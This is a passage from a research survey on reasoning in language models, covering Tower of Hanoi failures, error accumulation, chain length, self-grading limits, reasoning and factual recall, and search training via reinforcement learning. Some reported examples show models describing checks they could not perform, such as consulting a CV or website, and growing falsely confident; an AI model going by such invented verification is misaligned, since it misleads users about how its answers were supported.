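Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, blame the test conditions. They estimate that each Hanoi move takes about 8 tokens to write. A 13-disk solution has 8,191 moves, so no model could have written it out within 64,000 tokens.

The estimate is reasonable but doesn't explain a collapse at eight disks. The eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, or about 2,000 tokens. Khan and colleagues estimate that thinking before the answer uses another 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for moderately complex puzzles, which still leaves most of the budget unused.

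Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the output limit explains these failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Success still fell as they added disks, and the model struggled at around eight. The exact threshold is uncertain because they ran only ten trials per size, but the output limit can't be the whole explanation. Results were worse when two copies of the model took turns. The copies often made only legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

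The River Crossing results hold up less well. Under the puzzle's rules, a three-person boat can't carry more than five pairs across, yet Shojaee and colleagues used that boat for every puzzle with four or more pairs. The zero scores for six or more pairs are therefore not evidence about reasoning. On solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. It did worst with four or five pairs in a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of the puzzle's difficulty.

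Khan and colleagues also object that the models could not run code. They report that OpenAI's o4-mini, given Python, solved a crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four. This is weak evidence that code helps, since Gemini managed a much larger crossing with the same boat and no code. The better comparison is five pairs in a boat for three. Without tools, o4-mini failed, and in some runs it declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python it solved the same case, typically by writing a program that systematically searches the possible positions. These are a handful of chat sessions, but they suggest that the model could describe a working method that it couldn't carry out in text.

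One of Shojaee and colleagues' own results supports this view. When they put the optimal Hanoi algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The Hanoi collapse therefore still holds as a finding about 2025 models working in text alone, and the evidence suggests that they failed more at carrying out a plan than at finding one. The models also did think less near the collapse, but it is unclear why. Khan and colleagues compare this to a person who sees that a task is hopeless and stops trying.

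### How errors spread from step to step

Some collapse is expected in any task that allows no mistakes. Khan and colleagues calculate that a model with a 99.99% chance of getting each move right would finish all 8,191 moves of the 13-disk puzzle only 44% of the time.

A constant error rate doesn't produce a fall as steep as the observed one, though. A model that solves the six-disk puzzle 90% of the time would solve the eight-disk puzzle 65% of the time if its error rate per move stayed the same. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe the leading models as highly successful up to five or six disks, after which their success rate drops to zero. Either mistakes became more frequent as the solution grew or the models stopped before completing it.

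Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that mistakes become more frequent as a task goes on. Their prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total, so it doesn't need to recall facts or devise a plan. Qwen3-32B, answering without intermediate text, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below half within 15 turns.

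The researchers then edited the record of the model's earlier answers. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models handled a long record better, but the inserted errors still reduced their accuracy. The errors did not affect Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

That result is encouraging for long chains of thought, but it covers only errors in answers from earlier turns, whose reasoning was no longer in the context. A model may still be misled by a mistake it made 5,000 tokens earlier in the same chain.

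When given the whole list of words in a single turn, ordinary models answering directly could not reliably add more than six numbers, even with about a trillion parameters. With at least 80% of totals correct, DeepSeek R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5 never corrected itself, it made about one error in 10,000 steps. Majority voting over complete answers helped only slightly. Longer reasoning is clearly the remedy here, though how much it helps depends heavily on the model.

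Meyerson and colleagues solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error and without a long chain. Each call to the model received the current position and produced one move. The system asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, and it discarded malformed responses. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree, which is the worst case, the right move wins with probability

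1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, a wrong move wins the vote about once in 100 million steps, so the full solution has a 99% chance of having no errors, compared with practically zero without voting.

Fairly small models without long reasoning were good enough for this, but someone had to divide the task into steps in advance, and the correct move had to be the most likely answer at each step. Many open-ended questions meet neither condition. For the Tower of Hanoi, however, the experiment shows that the obstacle was accumulated error, because models that could not have finished the puzzle in one chain of reasoning could choose each move well enough.

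### Varying the length of the chain

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, argue that accuracy first rises and then falls as a chain of thought gets longer. Their cleanest evidence comes from small transformers they trained to add lists of numbers, controlling how many additions each written step covered. On a problem with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Longer problems needed more steps, and models with more layers needed fewer.

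They explain the peak as a trade-off. At each step, the model has to write down the next sub-problem and solve it. Small sub-problems are easier to solve, but every extra step is another chance to write one down wrongly. Their theory doesn't account for a model noticing and repairing its mistakes, so it may overstate how much length hurts models that check their work.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. The best chain length was 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives a similar trend from a different theory. But chains of 4 to 14 steps are short, and Wu and colleagues picked the best length from the same 60 solutions per question that they scored, which probably overstates how well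 that length works.

For reasoning models, whose chains are much longer, *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several chains for the same question. The longest chains were on average 5.4 to 18.8 percentage points less accurate than randomly chosen ones, depending on the model. This controls for the question's difficulty, but it can't show that length causes the errors. A model whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to keep writing, and stopping it early wouldn't necessarily have given the right answer.

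Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. In the first test, the models chose how long to reason, and the team ranked five answers to each question from shortest to longest. In the second, the prompt set the amount of reasoning. On logic puzzles in which the solver fills a grid from verbal clues, longer answers were consistently worse when the models chose the length. When the prompt set it, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and recovered, while the changes in OpenAI o3's accuracy were mostly noise. Much of the decline in the first test therefore seems to come from other differences between long and short attempts, rather than from the extra reasoning itself.

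On another task, requesting longer reasoning did lower accuracy. The model reads about two objects, such as an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant probabilities, and must say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. In its reasoning, it kept returning to the irrelevant numbers. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, but only when it chose how long to reason.

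Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out such failures, and they saw no decline on standard arithmetic tests. They showed that longer reasoning can make a model worse at an easy question, but not that it usually does. Distracting statements may also be a problem for search agents, since retrieved pages contain plenty of irrelevant material.

### One long chain or many attempts

In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared a single chain of reasoning that backtracks from its mistakes with many independent attempts that use the same total computation. They tested both on Sudoku and on CountDown, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They trained one set of models on the full record of a program that follows a path until it fails and then backs up, and the other only on correct solutions. The independent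 attempts did better on CountDown, but the single chain did better on Sudoku.

The two games differ in depth. CountDown takes three operations, so a new attempt requires little computation, whereas a hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells, and starting again discards a lot of correct work. The CountDown models with long chains had also learned to imitate a program that solved only 57% of the puzzles. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised their accuracy to almost 70%. It made the other models more accurate on the first attempt, but it also made their attempts so similar that extra ones added little.

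These models had at most 144 million parameters, and the comparison counted the parallel attempts as correct if any one of them was right. This scoring is fair for puzzles whose answers are trivial to check, but most questions also require a way to pick the right attempt.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how well models choose among their own solutions. Two open models each wrote 128 solutions to each problem in mathematics, code and puzzles, then graded them repeatedly. Even with the best grading method, the accuracy of the chosen solution levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing among eight attempts at computer tasks, levelled off 9 points below pass@8.

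More grading removes random error but not systematic error. Suppose a model ranks a wrong solution above a right one in 30% of gradings. Repeating the grading will usually put the right one first. If the model ranks the wrong solution higher in 70% of gradings, repetition makes the wrong choice more certain. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that such consistent misjudgments make up 91% to 99% of the ranking error that remains after a very large amount of grading.

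Merging solutions instead of choosing among them didn't reliably improve results. With one established merging method, going from 8 to 128 solutions per round used about 16 times as much computation and lowered accuracy on coding problems by 6 points. In a preliminary test, having a different model grade the solutions reduced the systematic error, which suggests that the grader needs to be independent of the solver.

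### The open problems solved in 2026

Mathematics has a very good independent way to check results: a proof checker, which is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, with a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is about a century of work for a single agent.

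The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. Terence Tao describes the proof in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026).

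In December 2026, Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. The answer is no. According to "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), an internal model found the counterexample, the company's researchers confirmed it, and proof checkers accepted a formal version. The paper is five pages long, but a proof's length does not show how much reasoning it took to find.

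These results show that the Hanoi collapse is not a general ceiling on what AI systems can work out. They are much weaker evidence about chain length, because neither came from an experiment that varied it while holding the number of agents, the human help and the available literature fixed. The Navier–Stokes effort in particular was parallel on a huge scale. A proof checker, which Buvanesh and colleagues' models lacked, also makes parallel attempts more useful, because one correct proof among 10,000 is enough if a program can recognise it.

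In principle, enough computation could have solved both problems without retrieval, since a theorem follows from definitions and axioms. Finding a published lemma can still save a system from having to rediscover it, and the dispute over Navier–Stokes is partly about how valuable an idea from elsewhere is.

### Why these results say little about missing facts

In nearly all of these experiments, the answer followed from the prompt. Sinha and colleagues even supplied the dictionary so that the model's recall could not affect the result. The experiments are therefore good evidence about computation and accumulated error, but they provide almost no evidence about what happens when a needed fact is missing.

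In one of Gema and colleagues' tasks, models had to predict students' grades from habits such as sleep and hours of study. Without examples, the longer Claude Opus 4 reasoned, the less weight it gave to study hours, which had the strongest correlation with the real grades (0.73), and the worse its predictions got. When the prompt included other students' habits and grades, the decline disappeared. A few examples gave the model information about how habits relate to grades in this group, which longer reasoning had not supplied.

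Zhao and colleagues compare their results on factual questions with the inverted curve of Wu and colleagues. The curves may look alike but can have different causes. In the addition task, a better chain length recovers the right total, but no length recovers a birthday that the model never stored. The other remedies also depend on the needed information being available. Voting on each step works when the right answer is already the most likely. A proof checker can judge a proof from the axioms alone, whereas checking a birthday requires a document that records it.

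## Experiments with longer reasoning on factual questions, without search

Two groups of closed-book experiments give seemingly conflicting results on whether reasoning helps a model recall facts, in large part because they compare different amounts of reasoning. In one group, models that reasoned for longer were hardly more accurate and often made more errors. In the other, models with reasoning switched on produced facts that they could hardly ever produce without it.

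### More reasoning, similar accuracy

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each at several reasoning lengths. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people commonly look up ("highest hockey stadium in india"). They also used all 824 questions from FRAMES, which often combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. They usually told the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then declined more than 80% of questions, so they removed that instruction for those two models.

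Accuracy barely changed for most models. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, with almost no effect on accuracy on any of the three sets. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 percentage points as its chains nearly tripled in length. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort. The clearest exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, whose accuracy on SimpleQA rose by more than 6 points as their budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens. However, the smallest budget often cut off their reasoning before it reached an answer, and increasing the budget from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

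Hallucination rates changed more. With longer reasoning, they rose on SimpleQA by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. They fell by about 4 points for Grok-3 mini and more than 12 for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs.

Majority voting over as many as 15 separate chains, by contrast, lowered hallucination rates for all five models tested, mostly by turning wrong answers into refusals. This is probably because wrong guesses differ from chain to chain, while "I don't know" is always the same answer. Accuracy still improved little, by 4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA and by about 1 point or less for most of the others.

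### Where the extra errors come from

Zhao and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same questions at two reasoning lengths. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer on SimpleQA, 95% of its new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. On the other two datasets, over 85% were.

The 95% figure is weak evidence by itself, because a new error can only replace a refusal or a correct answer, and this model gives few correct answers. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that it gets about 3.5% of SimpleQA questions right. The 25-point rise is more convincing, because lost correct answers could account for only a small part of it. Grok-3 mini shows the reverse pattern, with 93% of the SimpleQA errors that disappeared at high effort becoming refusals. Longer reasoning therefore mainly changes how often a model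 answers, and whether it answers more or less often depends on the model.

In another test, Zhao and colleagues removed the instruction to decline when unsure. Hallucination rates were much higher, at over 90% for Qwen3-8B, because the models usually guessed. The accuracy of GPT-5 and o3-mini still hardly changed with reasoning length. This is better evidence about recall than the main experiment, where a model could decline a question it would have answered correctly.

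### Confirmation bias

Zhao and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour support for an existing belief, makes models more likely to answer. In one example, gpt-oss-20b at low effort considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then mentioned checking his CV and a list on a website, neither of which it could open. It finished "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined another question when a 256-token budget cut its reasoning short. With 512 tokens and still no search tool, it wrote "It appears I'm getting confirmation" and gave a wrong answer.

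They also measured where the wrong final answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's chains. On SimpleQA, this was 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. They interpret this as the wrong answer appearing earlier, but it probably appeared after more tokens, because the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long. If it had appeared after the same number of tokens, its relative position would have dropped below 6%. Much more text also followed it at high effort. The wrong answer recurred more often in longer chains, as expected under confirmation bias, but correct answers may do so too, so the two need to be compared.

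*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) provides more direct evidence from models that answer questions about images. The models tended to assign a higher probability to their predicted answer when their reasoning mentioned it more often, even when it was wrong. In a small experiment, a Qwen3 model reasoned and answered repeatedly with access to all its earlier attempts. After one round, it assigned its answer a probability close to 1.

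*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) derives the same pattern from a simple model in which a first guess is never revised. Each new token tends to be consistent with the guess, so confidence grows while accuracy stays the same. This shows that sticking to a guess is enough to cause overconfidence, but the derivation assumes that language models do so.

Reasoning can also reduce confirmation bias. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models change their conclusions when given contrary evidence in a prompt. Most showed a bias towards their earlier conclusion, but thinking mode suppressed it in Qwen3-32B. That evidence came from outside the model, whereas in closed-book recall a model can check a guess only against its own text, which it may have invented to fit the guess.

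### Reasoning switched on and off

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compares answers given with and without reasoning by Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. All three models let users switch reasoning off without changing the weights, so a difference in results can't come from one mode having more facts stored. The team took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?", and sampled 100 answers to each question.

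Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, often by more at larger values of k. At some values, it nearly doubled pass@k for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. Breaking complex questions into parts seems unlikely to explain most of the gain on SimpleQA Verified, since about 90% of its questions need only one fact. Reasoning did not help more on the complex questions, though there were too few of them to rule out a moderate difference.

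A higher pass@k could also come from more varied guessing. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing four EntityQuestions templates with many possible answers. Single-attempt accuracy also improved, which more varied guessing alone would not explain.

### Meaningless text in place of reasoning

To test whether the content of the reasoning matters, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning chains with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On a single attempt, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With real reasoning, accuracy was about 28% and 57% on almost the same questions, so filler gave most of the benefit for a single answer, though it never fully matched real reasoning over many attempts.

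The researchers tried including the phrase only once, in case the model simply works better in reasoning mode because its training used that mode more. One copy helped less than repeating the phrase, so length has an effect of its own. Each extra token gives the network another position at which to process the question. But the model can't use filler to record a result for the next step, so filler adds parallel computation and not the serial steps of a written chain.

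The gains were limited. On SimpleQA Verified, they grew until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens.

Gekhman and colleagues ran these tests on one model with one filler phrase, and other studies have found that results depend on both. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler helps several open models, including the reasoning model Kimi K2.5. But a Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters improved only from 43% to 47% on a task that involves finding a letter in a recalled name, and did not improve on addition. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected, since a model can't process a question it hasn't read yet.

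*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that a smaller Qwen3 model benefited from every kind of filler when counting variables, but from none on an arithmetic task. In one multiplication test, its accuracy was 90.6% without filler, 1.5 points higher with Fibonacci numbers as filler, and nearly zero with lists of words such as animals and fruits.

### How related facts help and invented facts harm

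The rest of the benefit seems to come from the content of the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains on these questions rarely contained a derivation. The model mostly listed candidate answers, described searches it could not run, and recalled related facts. Gekhman and colleagues propose that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming.

They tested this by extracting the facts from each chain and removing any that repeated the question or stated its answer. They then gave the rest to the same model with reasoning switched off. As a control, they gave the model a meaningless sentence repeated to the same length. The facts helped considerably more than the control. On EntityQuestions, when the list replaced the chain in reasoning mode, the model did as well as it had with full reasoning and used far fewer tokens.

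For example, the model incorrectly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but correctly named Birendra when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. It also answered correctly without reasoning when given the list but not the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. The list may have helped by priming the model or by ruling out the first nine kings as answers, and this example doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

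The filter also allowed the answer to appear in other contexts. With a stricter filter that removed every mention of the answer, the facts helped less but still clearly beat the control. Related facts therefore seem to aid recall, though part of the original effect came from the facts including the answer's name.

The model can also invent the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each extracted fact with web search. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of chains with only correct facts led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

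Hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, so these gaps overstate the harm. The researchers therefore compared chains with and without false facts on the same question and fitted a line to the results. Its slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where 1 would mean no difference. If the line for SimpleQA Verified passes near the origin, then when chains without false facts answer a question correctly 50% of the time, chains with a false fact do so about 42% of the time. This doesn't prove that the false fact causes the error, because a chain that has already gone wrong may produce both. Inserting false facts into otherwise good chains would be a stronger test.

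Selecting only reasoning chains with correct facts raised expected accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. But this requires a way to check the facts, and a system with web search could also look up the answer directly.

Factual priming and confirmation bias probably both occur because what a model has already written affects what it writes next, whether or not the earlier text is true. A correct related fact can lead the model to the right answer, and an invented CV can make a wrong guess look well supported.

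### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the fact is missing from the model's weights or the model failed to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as Oasis playing their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. The model had to complete the sentence or answer a question after the text. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were correct. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions without the article, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis first played and who first played at the Boardwalk). The model had to get each question right more than half the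 time. They tested recall with and without reasoning, but tested storage only without it, so that a model could not work out a fact it had not stored.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25% to 33% without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it.

Recall seems to depend on how a model encountered a fact in training. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages, but without reasoning it recalled only 63.3% of those stored facts. For the most-viewed fifth, it had stored 99.5% of the facts and recalled 84.6% of those without reasoning. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when it reversed that order. Reversed questions were no harder than the others in multiple-choice form, so models could often recognise an answer that they couldn't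 produce. Rewording the questions made no significant difference.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from how the two are defined. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. A hundred words of context may also let a model infer an answer it never stored, although the researchers tried to remove guessable facts. Comparisons within the recall test don't have this problem, because they apply the same standard to both sides.

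Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points on facts from little-viewed pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. Their answers to a given question also became more consistent, so they were not just making more varied guesses.

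These percentages apply to Wikipedia, which model developers are likely to include in their training data. Models have probably stored a smaller share of the facts in local records or specialist catalogues.

### Training recall by reinforcement

If many errors are recall failures, training might fix some of them without teaching the model new facts. Two studies tried this with reinforcement learning and no search. Ma and Hewitt let gpt-oss-20b reason before answering questions from TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions, and rewarded it for correct final answers. Accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. It also rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, neither of which was in the training data. Training the model to imitate its own successful reasoning chains raised its TriviaQA accuracy only to 63.8%.

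Training lengthened the model's average reasoning chain on TriviaQA only slightly, from 94 to 107 tokens, and the correct answer often appeared sooner. For example, the model's output before training included the claim that Canada had never had a woman prime minister, but after training Kim Campbell's name appeared almost immediately.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer directly, without a chain of thought, and made sure no test question asked for a fact from the training set. Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% relative to its starting level. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, improved from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions. Voting over 32 answers from the untrained model helped only slightly, and prompting that model to reason step by step gave smaller and less consistent gains than training.

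Most of the newly correct answers were ones the models could already produce occasionally. After training, the models did about as well with one or two attempts as they had with 16 or 32 before. With 256 attempts, the original models nearly caught up with the trained ones.

The most useful training questions were those that a model had failed 128 times in a row. They made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone gave 83% of the full improvement. GRPO can't learn from a group of attempts that all fail, but a model that fails a question 128 times may still occasionally get it right. If it answers correctly once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Training repeats the question often enough for some of these rare successes to appear, and then reinforces them.

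Neither study found much improvement on SimpleQA. Ma and Hewitt's model went from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not a significant change. Its rate of exact matches with the reference answer rose significantly, from 1.8% to 3.3%, but part of that gain may only reflect wording closer to the reference, since training gave exact matches a higher reward. Two of Yang and colleagues' three models became slightly worse. Correct answers were probably too rare to reinforce, either because the models lacked the facts or because they almost never produced them.

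Both studies gave a refusal no more credit than a wrong answer, so some of the improvement may come from the models guessing on questions they used to decline. Accuracy scores alone don't show how many extra errors any such guessing caused.

*RING* (2026) proposes a more structured way to train recall. The model first memorises a collection of documents, then learns by reinforcement to write out the relevant passage from memory before it answers. Its reward depends partly on how closely the recalled title and text match the original.

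### Why the two sets of results differ

The most important difference is that Gekhman and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues' main experiment compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues also tested six models with reasoning off or at its minimum. The table shows their results on SimpleQA, where chains averaged about 190 to 620 tokens.

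| Model | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, short reasoning | Hallucination rate, no reasoning | Hallucination rate, short reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 48.6% | 33.1% |

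GPT-5 doubled its accuracy with fewer than 500 tokens of reasoning, and ten times as much reasoning added little more. The first few hundred tokens seem to be enough for a model to recall most of what it can, which also fits the declining returns from filler. But even short reasoning raised hallucination rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports similar harm on several factual question sets, but not on a set of school mathematics problems.

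The studies also score answers differently. If reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.5% to 2%, the chance of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts (pass@100) rises from 39% to 87%, but accuracy on a single attempt improves by only 1.5 percentage points. Majority voting won't select the correct answer if a wrong one is more common. A large gain in pass@k is therefore good evidence that a model can reach a fact, but a user who gets one answer may see very little improvement.

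Reasoning helps much more with facts a model has stored than with facts it lacks, and the proportion of each varies by model and question set. The two smaller Qwen3 models gained nothing on SimpleQA from short reasoning, perhaps because they had stored few of the answers. On FRAMES, where they could combine more familiar facts, their accuracy roughly doubled, from 8.3% to 17.0% for Qwen3-8B. But Qwen3-32B's gains in pass@k on SimpleQA Verified show that a model with a low score can still have more answers to recover.

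### Facts that a model cannot have stored

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on invented terms, for which there is nothing to recall. The terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis", are plausible but did not appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. When asked for the date of such a term, gpt-oss-20b invented an answer 55.0% of the time at low reasoning effort and 30.5% at medium effort. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, more reasoning had the opposite effect on this model.

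One possible reason is that Jung and Gonen counted only attempts that produced a final answer. At medium and high effort, the model often ran out of tokens first, and those unfinished attempts might have ended in more invented answers. The prompts also differed. Zhao and colleagues told the model to decline if it was unsure, so it already declined often at low effort, which left more room for invented answers to increase.

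*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, October 2026) tested models on additions to the game Minecraft that were documented after March 2025, with questions such as how much protection copper horse armour gives. Models trained on earlier data can't have the answers in their weights, so the right response is to admit not knowing. The team tested 13 models without retrieval, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning significantly reduced the rate of correct refusals in eight of them, by an average of 14 points, and did not significantly raise it in any.

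In many of the cases where a model no longer refused, it claimed that the item does not exist. A model that has never encountered an item can't know this, so Thakur and colleagues counted these claims as failures. The finding about reasoning changed when they counted the claims as refusals instead. Their prompt did not mention that the game might contain items newer than the model's training data, and they did not test whether such a warning would reduce these claims.

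## How reinforcement learning trains a model to search

A model that lacks a fact can look it up, provided it searches when it needs to, writes a query that finds the right page and reads the result correctly. One way to teach these skills is to train the model to imitate examples of good searching, but such examples are hard to collect in large numbers. Search-R1 and many of its successors instead have the model practise searching on questions with known answers, and reinforce the attempts that lead to correct answers.

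### A rollout with a search engine

Jin and colleagues start each rollout with a short prompt instructing the model to reason whenever it gets new information, search if it lacks some knowledge, and answer once it needs nothing more. The model puts its reasoning, queries and answer between different pairs of tags so that a program can recognise them. The prompt includes no advice on when a search is worthwhile or how to break up a question, because they wanted to see what the model would learn by itself.

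The model writes until it closes a query or an answer. After a query, the program pauses the model, runs the search and pastes the top three passages into the context between another pair of tags. The model then continues writing. An answer ends the rollout. If the model stops without either, the program inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and lets it continue. Each of these turns counts as one action, and the limit is four, so the published algorithm allows at most three searches and an answer. A rollout that uses its fourth action on a search ends without an answer and scores zero.

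These rollouts are short compared with long chains of thought. Jin and colleagues capped each response at 500 tokens, the retrieved text at 500, and the whole sequence at 4,096.

One example question in the Search-R1 paper is where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A model trained by reinforcement learning without search wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The Search-R1 model searched for the fragrance and found that it was by Britney Spears, then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It then ran a third search for McComb's location, although the second search had already returned the state.

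### The objective

Search-R1 adjusts the model's weights to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(trained model ‖ original model).

Here x is the question, y is a rollout and r is the reward, which is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's. Its weight β is only 0.001, so the model can change substantially if that increases the reward.

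The model writes the reasoning, queries and answer in y, and the search engine supplies the passages. Ordinary training by gradient descent would need to calculate how a small change in the weights alters the retrieved passages, which is impossible through a search engine. Reinforcement learning avoids this calculation by treating the engine as part of the environment. It needs only the finished rollouts, their scores and the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

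### One update, worked through

For their main results, Jin and colleagues used PPO, an algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards. They also tested GRPO, which replaces that network with a comparison between rollouts and is easier to work out by hand. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, give the usual formula for the advantage of rollout i, which is the weight it carries in the update:

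Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model attempts the *Levity* question five times. In one rollout it searches for the film, then for Ed Solomon, and correctly answers "American". The other four answers are wrong. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2, and each wrong rollout has an advantage of (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5.

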